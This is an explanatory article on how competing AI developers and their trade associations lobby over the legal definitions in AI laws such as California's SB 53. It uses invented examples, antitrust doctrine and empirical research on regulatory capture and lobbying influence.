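# How competing AI developers jointly shape the legal definitions that govern them

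## What a legal definition decides and who lobbies over it

Governments in the United States and Europe now regulate artificial intelligence through statutes, and a statute applies only to what its definitions cover. If a law places duties on "developers" and a company falls outside the definition of that word, the company has no duties under the law, however strict the rest of the text is. A number, an adjective or an exception can make that difference, so companies that build AI put considerable effort into the wording, much of it jointly. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon compete for the same customers, but they also belong to trade associations, which companies fund to represent them to lawmakers. Joint lobbying means that rivals seek the same change in a law through such an association or a shared letter.

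*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that nobody can enforce or obey a rule about a category of product without some way to tell which products belong to it. A company that cannot tell may spend money on duties it does not have, or neglect duties it does have and pay a penalty. Industry groups therefore have a public-spirited reason to ask for clear definitions and a commercial reason to ask for narrow ones, and a lobbyist who calls a term "vague" may want either.

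### The five parts of a definition

Suppose a state enacts these three sentences:

> Any person who trains an AI model using more than 10^25 operations must publish safety tests of that model. This duty does not apply to models that only forecast the weather. The Department of Technology may change the number of operations by regulation.

The words "any person who trains" fix who has the duty, and "an AI model" fixes what the duty concerns. The number is the threshold, above which the duty applies. The sentence about weather is an exclusion: it takes out something that the definition would otherwise cover. The last sentence settles who may update the definition. Five invented developers all owe the duty:

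- Alder sells a chatbot and trained its model with 2×10^26 operations.
- Birch is a university laboratory with a language model at 3×10^25.
- Cedar is a company with an image generator at 4×10^25.
- Dogwood is a start-up with a chatbot at 2×10^25.
- Elm is a bank that trained a language model with 1.5×10^26 operations for its own staff.

Now change one part at a time and leave the rest of the law as it was.

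| Part | Original wording | New wording | Who drops out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has the duty | any person | any company | Birch |
| What it concerns | an AI model | an AI model that generates text | Cedar |
| Threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | Birch, Cedar, Dogwood |
| Exclusion | weather models | weather models, and models that only the developer's own staff use | Elm |
| Who may update | the Department, by regulation | the legislature, on the Department's advice | nobody yet |

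Changing one digit of the threshold exempts three of the five developers from the law. The new exclusion exempts Elm, even though its model is larger than those three developers' models combined, because size doesn't matter once an exclusion applies. Alder remains covered in both cases.

The change in the last row would matter later. If a newcomer, Fir, found better training methods and in three years matched Alder's chatbot with only 8×10^24 operations, the Department could lower the number under the original law to cover Fir. Under the new wording, the legislature would have to pass another statute. According to *Legal Considerations*, agencies can act faster and often know the subject better, while a statute has more democratic legitimacy and gives opponents fewer grounds to challenge it in court. Under the original law, the Department could also raise the number and release Dogwood from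 the law.

A 2025 version of SB 53, the bill that became California's law on frontier AI developers, would have let the Attorney General revise the definition of "large developer" by regulation. Encode (2025), an advocacy group that supported the bill, praised this clause, but lawmakers later struck it. Instead, a state department sends the legislature yearly recommendations (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

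The word that joins two tests matters as much as the numbers in them. Suppose the invented law had a second test, annual revenue above $500 million, and only Alder and Elm earned that much. If "and" joined the tests, the law would no longer cover Birch, Cedar and Dogwood. If "or" joined them, it would still cover all five developers, along with any large retailer that trained a tiny model to predict its sales. *Legal Considerations* finds a similar change in SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. An early version had an alternative test that widened the definition, and the final version had an additional test that narrowed it.

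### Counting operations

The operations in the invented law are arithmetic. One FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. To train a model, a developer's computers adjust billions of internal numbers again and again until the output improves, and the training compute is the total count of operations this takes. The figure 10^26, which recurs in American AI legislation, is a one with 26 zeros after it. A chip that performed 10^15 operations every second would need about 3,200 years to get there; 10,000 such chips would need about 116 days. (Engineers also write FLOPS, with a capital S, for operations per second. That is a speed, and the laws count a total.)

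Legislators like this measure because developers can estimate it before training starts and others can verify it. Its weakness is that compute is a proxy for a model's abilities, which are themselves a proxy for the risk. *Legal Considerations* warns that these layered proxies drift from their purpose as methods improve, as in Fir's case. A company may also aim for a total just below the threshold.

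A higher level of government can override the definition through preemption, which bars lower levels from making their own rules on a subject. Congress can preempt state laws, for example, and a state can preempt city laws. A preemption clause must define the subject it covers, so the same dispute over wording arises again.

### The associations

Six organisations turn up repeatedly in the American lobbying over these texts, and they represent rather different people.

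BSA, the Business Software Alliance, represents companies that sell software to other businesses. In an August 21, 2025 letter to a California committee opposing SB 53, it listed 40 members in a footnote (BSA, 2025). They included OpenAI, Microsoft, Cohere and IBM, which all sell AI models to businesses, as well as Oracle, Salesforce, SAP and Databricks. Google, Amazon, Meta and Anthropic were not on the list.

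TechNet is a network of technology executives with a broader reach. TechNet's *Member Announcements* include OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Scale AI and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. In June 2026 the chief legal officers of Google and Amazon sat on a TechNet council, so the group brings together at least four of the companies that compete hardest over AI models. Axios' *TechNet's new members include chips, AI companies* (2024), which broke the news that Cohere had joined, reported that growing companies want such groups for support and "to fight off any bills they don't want."

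The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), founded in 1972, lobbies in Washington, the American states, Brussels and London. Its *Board of Directors & Executives* lists people from Google, Amazon and Apple. NetChoice represents online businesses and favours light regulation. Both groups also challenge laws in court after failing to stop them, sometimes together. NetChoice's *About Us* lists their joint challenges to the content-moderation laws of Florida and Texas.

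Companies pay to be partners of Chamber of Progress, which calls itself a center-left industry coalition, but the group states in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* that partners cannot vote on or veto its positions.

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) is a general business group rather than a technology group. The executives in its *Board of Directors Bios* come from a cheese maker, water utilities, banks, hospital chains, Chevron, Disney and AT&T, and none from a company that trains frontier models. On AI, it largely represents businesses that use the technology, so it has a strong interest in laws on automated hiring or lending and a weaker one in a bill about training compute.

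Membership in an association shows which companies fund it and can influence it, but not whether each member agreed with every letter it sent. Anthropic supported SB 53 in September 2025, while TechNet, which had announced Anthropic as a member, was asking for changes to the bill. A letter signed by five associations may also represent far fewer than five separate sets of companies, because one company can belong to several associations. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, lists both CCIA and BSA among its memberships.

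The Frontier Model Forum is a business league under tax law, but it works on safety and security practice. *Our mission* states that the group "does not engage in lobbying." *Membership* lists its members in June 2025 as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The group defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. This definition includes no FLOP count, changes as newer models come into wide use, and serves only to decide who may join.

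Super PACs are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. They try to influence who writes the law rather than its text. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz back the best-known AI example (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*).

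### Where the wording changes

A company or association can define terms before any legislator sees them by writing a model bill, which is draft legislation that it offers to several legislatures. Whoever writes the draft chooses the first version of every definition, and everyone else has to argue for changes. Associations have long campaigned in many states at once. NetChoice, for example, led a 30-state campaign for new laws on access to the online accounts of people who have died.

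Once a legislator introduces a bill, committees examine it and lobbyists write to the committees. LegiScan's *CA SB53* dates each step for one such bill, SB 53. A senator introduced it on January 7, 2025, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0 on May 28. Three committees of the other chamber, the Assembly, then considered it in turn. BSA sent its letter while the bill was with the last of them, the Appropriations Committee, eight days before that committee approved it with amendments. BSA quoted the bill's definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "dangerous capability" and objected that together they gave developers no measurable threshold, but it proposed no replacement wording for either term.

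Lobbyists fit their arguments to their audience. An appropriations committee looks at what a bill will cost, so when CalChamber (2025) and its co-signers wrote to one about AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, they called the bill a "cost driver" and complained that it covered even low-risk uses. They were objecting to the reach of a definition, but they framed the objection in terms of money. Some groups go further in their letters and ask legislators to drop most of a bill. NetChoice (2026) told a Connecticut committee to keep the educational provisions of an AI bill as a separate law and to drop the new mandates.

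Groups also register a formal position on a bill. "Oppose" means they want it to fail. "Oppose unless amended" means they will drop their opposition in return for certain changes, which gives the bill's author something to bargain over. By September 11, 2025, CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet had registered as "oppose unless amended" on SB 53, while Chamber of Progress simply opposed it. Groups sometimes stay opposed after winning concessions. In August 2025, CCIA (2025) and its co-signers thanked a Senate committee for amendments to AB 1064, a bill on children and AI, and agreed that these "generally improve the pre-existing language", but remained opposed.

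The most consequential changes to a bill can come after the main committee work, when the full chamber amends it on the floor. The Assembly amended SB 53 this way on September 5. When the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reheard the bill on September 11, it listed more than a dozen ways lawmakers had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns" since the committee's July vote, including a higher revenue threshold. The committee's staff noted that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. The Assembly passed the bill on September 12. The Senate had approved an earlier text in May and could now only accept or reject the Assembly's version. It accepted that version by 29 votes to 8 on September 13, eight days after the floor amendments.

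A governor then signs or vetoes the bill. Newsom could not rewrite SB 1047 in 2024, so the associations that opposed it asked for a veto. Chamber of Progress had already objected to the bill in both houses of the legislature before it joined that request. The veto killed every definition in the bill. Newsom also appointed an expert group, whose report became the basis of the narrower SB 53. Governors elsewhere can bargain more directly. In New York, a governor may agree to sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass a second one to amend it.

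Wording can still change after a bill becomes law if the statute lets an agency write regulations. The agency can add detail to a statutory definition but generally cannot override it. It publishes a draft, invites comments and often revises the draft, and the associations routinely comment. In August 2026 California's labour agency revised its draft rules under a law that lets workers sue employers on the state's behalf. Two weeks later CalChamber (2026) and its allies sent comments and recommendations on the revised text.

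## Why rival companies lobby together

When a lobbyist persuades a legislature to narrow a definition, every company the law no longer covers benefits, including those that paid nothing towards the lobbying. The economist Mancur Olson made this the central problem of *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a change of wording would save each of ten companies $1 million, and the campaign to win it would cost $3 million. Together the companies would come out $7 million ahead. But no company would pay for the whole campaign alone, and each does best by letting the other nine pay, which economists call free-riding. If all ten try to free-ride, nobody lobbies.

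Olson also explained how groups overcome the free-rider problem. One member may have so much at stake that it pays for everything. A company that stood to save $4 million would fund the campaign itself and let the others benefit. An association can also offer its members benefits that outsiders cannot get, such as early news of bills or introductions to officials, and spend part of the fees on lobbying. The growing companies that join TechNet for support as well as its lobbying fit this account.

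Small groups with a lot at stake can beat large groups in which each person loses a little. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler gave the example of American quotas on imported oil. He estimated that they cost the country at least $5 billion a year and thought voters would reject them in a direct and informed vote. But voters cannot vote on every issue separately, so they leave such matters to representatives, while the refiners who gain from a quota follow it closely. Stigler concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and mainly serves the industry's interests.

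Later writers called this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry bends regulation away from the public interest and towards itself. Stigler never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. An anniversary essay in ProMarket describes overclaiming as perhaps the article's most notable weakness and cites the sentence about "acquired" regulation as the main example.

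### Which industries use associations

American lobbyists have to file reports that name their client, the issue and the money involved, so researchers can measure how much lobbying runs through associations. In *Competition and Political Organization*, Bombardini and Trebbi (2012) matched almost 3,450 clients in the 1999 to 2001 reports on trade policy to industries by hand. They then calculated how much of each industry's lobbying spending came from individual companies rather than associations. Depending on the sample, the companies' share was above 90 per cent in 40 to 55 per cent of industries and below 10 per cent in 15 to 20 per cent of them.

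Companies tended to lobby together in industries with many producers and similar products, and alone in industries with a few large producers and distinctive products. Free-riding by itself would suggest the reverse, since it should be worst where there are many competitors. Bombardini and Trebbi explain the result with a model of tariffs. If a maker of plain cardboard boxes won a tariff that protected only its own kind of box, its customers would switch to another domestic box as soon as it raised the price. It and its competitors therefore need a tariff on all boxes. A company whose customers won't switch can profit from a tariff on its own product.

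The pattern is modest. Industries with the least interchangeable products had an individual share of lobbying about 4 to 6 percentage points higher than the rest. Estimates of the difference in the underlying tendency are larger, at 18 to 28 points, but part of it is not visible in the observed shares because they cannot fall below 0 or exceed 100 per cent. The link with concentration weakened when the calculation also included interchangeability.

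The largest frontier AI developers each belong to several associations, although the industry's economics might suggest that they would lobby alone. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, found a strong tendency towards concentration among the most capable models, because training is expensive and serving one more user costs very little.

Rival companies lobby together partly because a statutory definition of "frontier model" applies to all of them, whereas a tariff can protect a single product. Bombardini and Trebbi cite survey evidence that companies lobby jointly mostly for general laws. Rival chatbots also do many of the same jobs, and companies that sell similar products, such as cardboard boxes, have more reason to lobby together. Most members of the trade groups BSA and CalChamber come from other, less concentrated industries, which also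 favors joint lobbying.

If this reasoning holds, AI developers are likely to lobby alone on matters that affect one company, such as a government contract, and together on general wording. Associations are also likely to work hardest on laws that affect ordinary businesses, such as those on automated decisions. These predictions are extrapolations, since the evidence comes from trade lobbying about 25 years ago.

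### What companies want from the wording

Most joint requests aim to narrow a definition for everyone. If a law on automated hiring excludes tools that only correct spelling, every company that sells or uses such tools gains and no rival loses. These requests are the easiest for a trade association to make.

A company may instead want a legal definition that burdens a competitor. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive a competitor out and hopes to recover the money later. Raising a rival's costs doesn't require selling at a loss. The rival cuts its output quickly, and the dominant company can raise its price or market share at once. The paper's examples include a mandatory product standard, which may shut rivals out while costing the dominant company almost nothing.

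A dominant company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule lets it raise its price by more than its average cost rises. Suppose a testing duty adds 10 cents per user per month to a large chatbot company's costs and $2 to its small competitors' costs. If the small companies raise their prices by $1 and absorb the rest, the large company can also charge $1 more without losing customers and keep 90 cents of it. Salop and Scheffman add that a rule can raise an industry's profits even if it burdens large and small companies equally, provided that something keeps newcomers out, customers tolerate higher prices, and the cost of each extra unit rises by more than the average cost.

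Companies also lobby for uniform laws. A developer that sells in five states with five definitions of "frontier model" has to check every model against five tests and keep five sets of paperwork. A shared definition removes that extra expense whether it is strict or lenient, so competitors can agree to seek one before they agree on what it should be. They may still disagree over which law other states should copy, because a company that already complies with a strict law has less to lose from its spread than a company that no law yet covers.

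### Four companies and one number

Four invented companies, Heron, Kestrel, Plover and Wren, train AI models and belong to the same association. A bill would require safety tests from any developer that has used more than 10^25 operations to train a model, and the association is deciding whether to lobby for a threshold of 10^26 instead. The tests cost each developer that must run them $10 million a year, whatever its size. The last two columns of the table show how each company's yearly profit would change if the association succeeds.

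| Company | Annual revenue | Largest model (operations) | Effect if they serve different customers | Effect if they serve the same customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heron | $22 billion | 4×10^26 | none | −$11 million |
| Kestrel | $2 billion | 2×10^26 | none | −$1 million |
| Plover | $200 million | 6×10^25 | +$10 million | +$20 million |
| Wren | $40 million | 2×10^25 | +$10 million | +$12 million |

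If the companies serve different customers, only the cost of the tests matters. Heron and Kestrel pay it under either number, and Plover and Wren escape it under the higher one. Nobody loses, so the association can ask for 10^26. (Heron and Kestrel have no reason to help pay for the campaign, which is Olson's problem again.)

If the companies compete for the same customers, Heron profits from the lower threshold in the bill. The tests would cost Plover 5 per cent of its revenue and Wren 25 per cent. Suppose both raise their prices and lose a tenth of their sales, $20 million for Plover and $4 million for Wren. The tests cost Heron and Kestrel little relative to their revenue, so they keep their prices and pick up these customers in proportion to their size, which adds $22 million in sales for Heron and $2 million for Kestrel. If half of every dollar of sales is profit, the lower threshold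 brings Heron $11 million a year and Kestrel $1 million. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove this gain, so Heron now prefers the bill as it stands, and the association has no common position on the threshold.

Suppose the association considers a threshold of 10^27, which would exempt all four companies from the tests. If they serve different customers, each saves $10 million and all four agree. If they serve the same customers, Kestrel, Plover and Wren still come out ahead, but Heron ends up $1 million worse off, because it saves $10 million on tests but loses the $11 million it gained from the burden on its competitors. If Heron had more models to test and paid $12 million for testing, it would side with the others.

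An association's members divide over a threshold when it burdens some of them more than others and they sell to the same customers. The association can then take no position on the number and object to something all its members dislike, such as a vague term. BSA's letter on SB 53 fits this pattern, since it complained that the bill gave developers no measurable threshold but did not propose one, though BSA may just have had no number ready. Developers have split openly over SB 53 and over bills on companion chatbots.

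### What antitrust law allows

Under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, competitors can go to prison for fixing prices together, but two Supreme Court decisions generally protect them when they agree on what to ask of a legislature.

Railroads and truckers fought for decades over a legal threshold, the maximum weight of a truck. Stigler compared state limits from the early 1930s and found that they were tighter where the average railroad haul was shorter, which is where trucks competed hardest with trains. In the 1950s a group of eastern railroads hired a publicity firm to turn the public and lawmakers against truckers, often through statements that seemed to come from independent citizens. Truckers blamed the campaign for the Pennsylvania governor's veto of a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks, and they sued. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr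 Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court ruled for the railroads despite their misleading publicity. The Court reasoned that the Sherman Act governs business conduct and does not stop people from joining together to seek a law, even one that would harm their competitors.

*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) extended this to officials in the executive branch. A small coal company accused the miners' union and the large coal companies of trying to drive small ones out of business. Among other things, they had together asked the Secretary of Labor to set a high minimum wage for companies that sold coal to a federal power authority. The Court held that joint efforts to influence officials do not break the antitrust laws, even if the aim is to eliminate competition. But a union and one set of employers could still be liable for agreeing to impose a wage on other employers.

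Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, Heron and Kestrel could jointly ask a legislature for a threshold of 10^25 even if they openly intended to hurt Plover. The doctrine does not protect shams, such as a series of baseless objections that a company files only to tie up a competitor in proceedings. It covers only the request, not the conduct that the companies want permission for.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a deliberate slowdown of AI development and for an antitrust exemption that would let rivals coordinate it, according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, developers can lawfully ask Congress for that exemption together, but the doctrine would not protect an agreement among themselves to slow down without it. Senators had already tried to add a narrow exemption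 for AI companies to the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

Most of the antitrust specialists who answered a question about an antitrust exemption for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed one, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller likewise sees more room for joint safety work under existing law than the debate suggests.

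The protection also weakens when companies write the rule themselves. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes a model electrical code that many American states and cities adopt with little change. In 1980 it considered approving plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, and its allies signed up 230 people as members to vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to treat this as petitioning because the association was not a legislature, even though legislatures copied its code, and because people with a financial interest in the result had taken part in the decision.

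The limits of Noerr protection matter for AI laws that refer to outside standards. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". Suppose a statute went further and exempted any model that had passed an "industry-consensus" safety test. The companies that wrote the test would control part of the statutory definition. Noerr would protect them if they lobbied together for the clause, but they would risk an antitrust suit if they packed the committee that wrote the test to make sure a competitor's kind of model failed.

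Even if the companies had no immunity, the competitor could lose, because it would have to prove that they restrained competition unreasonably. It would also have a harder case if its only injury came from the statute, because the damages in *Allied Tube* came from the code's own influence on buyers and not from its adoption by governments.

One specialist who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought that a standards body might handle AI safety within current law. Another warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

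European Union law has no equivalent of the Noerr immunity, and courts apply its competition rules to what companies agree to do. In a 2018 case about Roche and Novartis, the EU's Court of Justice held that companies with competing medicines break those rules if they agree to spread misleading information about one medicine's side effects to regulators, doctors and the public. The American railroads won despite a misleading campaign, so misleading claims put a joint campaign at greater legal risk in Brussels than in Washington.

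Ordinary lobbying carries little antitrust risk in either the US or the EU. The EU treaty requires EU institutions to maintain a dialogue with "representative associations". The two systems are closer on private standards. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a standard as normally harmless if anyone in the market can take part, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and access to the standard is on fair terms. A packed vote like the one over plastic conduit would be hard to reconcile with those conditions.

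### Do large developers want strict rules?

Critics of AI regulation often say that the largest developers welcome strict rules because small competitors cannot afford them. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, made this argument in September 2026. Godoy reported him saying that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge." He gave this as a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Law360 reported the same suspicion under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse".

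Economic history gives the suspicion some support. Stigler proposed that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry, and noted that the federal aviation board had allowed no new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Regulation can also favour large companies when they have not tried to control entry. The Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the views of the economist Sam Peltzman, who accepts that rules may improve safety and still hurt small competitors. His examples are drug approval, which large companies can afford more easily than small innovators, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, which led many smaller banks to leave the market.

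Vipra and Korinek warn AI regulators to watch for lobbying that deters new companies. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and cites this as a reason not to pass special laws for new technologies at all.

The main objection is that most trade groups have opposed these rules. BSA, CCIA, CalChamber and Chamber of Progress fought SB 53 or asked for changes, but if their members expected strict laws to protect them, these groups should have welcomed the bill or asked for a tougher version. One reply is that associations speak for many companies that would bear the costs without gaining any protection from competitors, so a large developer could oppose a bill through its association and privately be glad to see it pass. That is possible, but showing it would take evidence about the developer itself,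 because the association's letters would look the same either way.

The wording of the laws also makes it harder to argue that large developers lobby to keep out newcomers. California's law places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so those duties don't apply to smaller start-ups. A company just below that threshold might hesitate to grow past it, but this is a much weaker barrier than a licence that every newcomer must obtain.

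Stigler's evidence suggests why such exemptions are common. When the government shared out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily oil use and the largest 3.8 per cent, because small companies have more influence in politics than in the market. A rule that shut out small AI developers would more likely look like the 10^25 threshold in Heron's case, with no revenue test and a fixed cost for every developer above it, and the largest developers would defend it.

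## How to tell whether lobbying changed a definition

Economic theory can suggest what companies will ask for, but it can't show whether a legislature changed a definition because they asked. Suppose an association asks for a threshold of 10^26 operations instead of 10^25, and the law that passes contains 10^26. People who discuss such a case often treat four claims as one: the association took part, it got what it wanted, its lobbying caused the change, and the change harmed the public. A letter in a committee's file proves the first claim, and the letter and the final text together prove the second. Neither document shows what the legislators would have done without the letter. Even if the letter changed their minds, 10^26 might still be the better threshold for the public.

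### Influence and capture

A group has influence if its lobbying changed the outcome. Capture also requires that the change hurt the public. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, add that such changes must be consistent or repeated and must come about "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They think anyone who alleges capture should describe the public interest precisely enough that others could prove the description wrong, and show that policy moved away from that interest towards the industry's. They also want evidence that the industry intended this shift and did enough to plausibly cause a good part of it. An industry may benefit from a rule without capturing the regulator, whether by coincidence, by someone's mistake, or because the rule is good for everybody.

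In the chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter complains that several generations of researchers have found correlations between what regulators did and what the industry wanted, but few have ruled out other explanations. For example, officials may be representing the people who elected them, or the public and the industry may want the same thing on that issue.

A leaked memo in which an AI company's lobbyist boasted of having won a definition would be weak evidence that lobbying changed it. A famous letter about American railroads has the same weakness. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads. Olney predicted that the commission would satisfy the public's demand for supervision and come to share the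 railroads' views. Writers have since quoted the letter as evidence that the railroads captured their regulator, but Carpenter and Moss answer that it shows only what one interested lawyer expected.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a completely new policy and agency. Under weak capture, the rule still does more good than harm, but less good than it could have. They expect weak capture to be common, and they object to treating any sign of capture as a reason to abolish the rule. By this standard, a law whose definition lobbyists had narrowed would be a case of weak capture at most, as long as the remaining duties were worth having.

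In an essay on ProMarket, Carpenter proposes using the intent of enacted statutes to determine the public interest. That works for an agency, because an observer can compare its rules with the statute behind them. It helps much less with a definition in a bill, because the lobbying takes place before there is a statute to compare it with. Most disputes over AI definitions concern bills, so the evidence can often support a finding of influence but only rarely one of capture.

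### Asking people who were there

Much lobbying is private, so some researchers interview people who have seen it. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts, including a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and think tank researchers in the United States and Europe. They showed the experts a table of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

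| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that named it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | steer which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | meet officials, hold dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | fund researchers and lend them computing power | 10 |
| Information management | withhold facts or release only flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | trade on the prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
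| Media capture | sponsor content and events, cultivate journalists | 7 |

The experts mentioned trade associations when discussing advocacy. One called the appearance of industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments tend to defer to it. A letter from an association creates that appearance, even though two of the European experts thought larger companies have more control over what associations decide.

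Most of the experts worried about rules that were too weak or absent, and only three talked about companies using AI policy against competitors. This is some evidence against the theory that large developers want strict rules to keep out competitors. Most of the experts did not believe that companies had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI.

The counts record how many experts thought a channel important, not how often it changed a text. Wei and colleagues did not choose their experts at random or approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time, and the table they showed the experts may have prompted some of the answers. No government in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI then, so the experts were describing attempts to influence laws that did not exist yet. One expert mentioned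 an attempt to narrow a definition, a push in Europe to raise a compute threshold.

### Counting comments and changes

American federal agencies give researchers firmer evidence, because each rulemaking leaves a draft, a final text and dated comments.

Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, used this record to study more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that comments from businesses influenced the final rules, that comments from others did not, and that businesses had more influence when they submitted a larger share of the comments. But they used historical records, not an experiment, so the pattern could have another cause. Businesses might, for instance, comment most on the rules that agencies are readiest to soften. In a later review of the field, *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (2019), Susan Webb Yackee notes that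 a bias towards business does not necessarily mean that business has captured an agency, and that reliance on non-experimental data has made it difficult to say anything definite about causes.

Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, summarise Love's explanation that agencies cite comments, often from well-funded groups whose requests they reject, to show a court that they considered them. An agency's acknowledgment of a comment is therefore weak evidence that it conceded anything.

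A group's chance of success also depends on what it asks for. In *When Will They Listen?*, Shapiro looked at federal rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues that commenters raised. Requests only for clearer language succeeded more than half the time, while requests to change policy succeeded significantly less often. Agencies rarely changed a policy because someone questioned its legal basis. The higher success rate of requests for clearer language gives lobbyists a reason to present a narrower definition as a clearer one.

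*Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026), the most detailed study of this type, breaks rules into single requirements, such as a deadline or a duty to report. It compares the draft and final versions of 36 Environmental Protection Agency rulemakings, 29 of which yielded a total of 12,243 usable requirements. Fan and Yao used a language model to match these requirements with about 70,000 comments and checked its work by hand. The agency revised 69.0 per cent of the requirements that five or more commenters had addressed and 51.5 per cent of the rest.

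The agency revised about 6,300 of the 12,243 requirements, but comments addressed only 684, so at least 89 per cent of the revised requirements had drawn no comment that Fan and Yao could match to them. They point to other causes, including review by the White House budget office, second thoughts among the agency's own experts, deadlines and the threat of lawsuits. Opposition made little difference to whether a requirement changed. The agency revised 62.3 per cent of the requirements with at least one opponent and 68.3 per cent of those with at least one supporter, a gap that could be chance.

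These numbers probably understate what organised groups do. More than half of all comments to the agency arrived only as attachments, which is how many organisations send theirs, and Fan and Yao recovered only 1,634 of them for the analysis. They also left out clauses that only define a term, and definitions may change more or less often than duties. When they compared requirements within the same rulemaking, they could no longer distinguish the link between comments and revision from no link. Contentious rulemakings may attract comments and also change a lot.

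Tran and colleagues looked for information capture in AI policy, in which companies gain control over regulators through the volume and complexity of the information they provide. They gathered 40 federal proposals and requests for information from ten agencies, dropped form letters and comments under two pages, and counted the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664 comments. If AI companies worked that way in public comments, their comments should cite the most sources.

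Businesses cited fewer sources in their comments than any other group except individuals. A business comment of typical length cited about four. At equal length, comments from trade associations cited 1.7 times as many, and those from universities and civil society groups 2.3 to 2.4 times as many. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues suspect a division of labour in which the company writes informally and its association argues in the regulator's own terms.

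Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the theory of information capture. Their result is evidence against the version in which companies overwhelm officials with research. It is weaker evidence against the version in which companies use inside knowledge, the advantage that worries critics, because a company describing its own training runs cites nobody. Tran and colleagues also could not test whether any comment changed anything, because many of the 40 proceedings have not led to a regulation.

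### Tracing copied text

Software can detect borrowed wording in bills. In 2016 Matthew Burgess and colleagues built the Legislative Influence Detector, which searches state bills for passages that also appear in model bills. It uses a method that biologists developed to find matching stretches in molecular sequences, so it can spot a copied passage even if someone has changed a few words. The tool found 14,137 cases in which a state bill reused text from a model bill, and 45,405 in which one state's bill reused text from another's.

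In 2019 USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published a larger search of nearly a million bills. They found at least 10,000 that legislators had copied almost entirely from model legislation over eight years, and more than 2,100 of these became law. The model legislation came from political advocacy organisations as well as industry.

Copied text is better evidence of influence than a matching request because it shows where the words came from, but it doesn't show why legislators adopted them. A legislator may already want a policy and borrow a lobbyist's draft to save time. The lobbyist then had no effect on whether the law passed, but did shape its wording, which is what matters for a definition.

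The method also has trouble with short passages. A definition may be one sentence long, and legal drafters reuse standard phrases, so a fifteen-word match proves little. Matches can mislead, too, when a legislator copies a definition from another state's statute, because the copied text can include industry wording even if no one lobbied in the second state.

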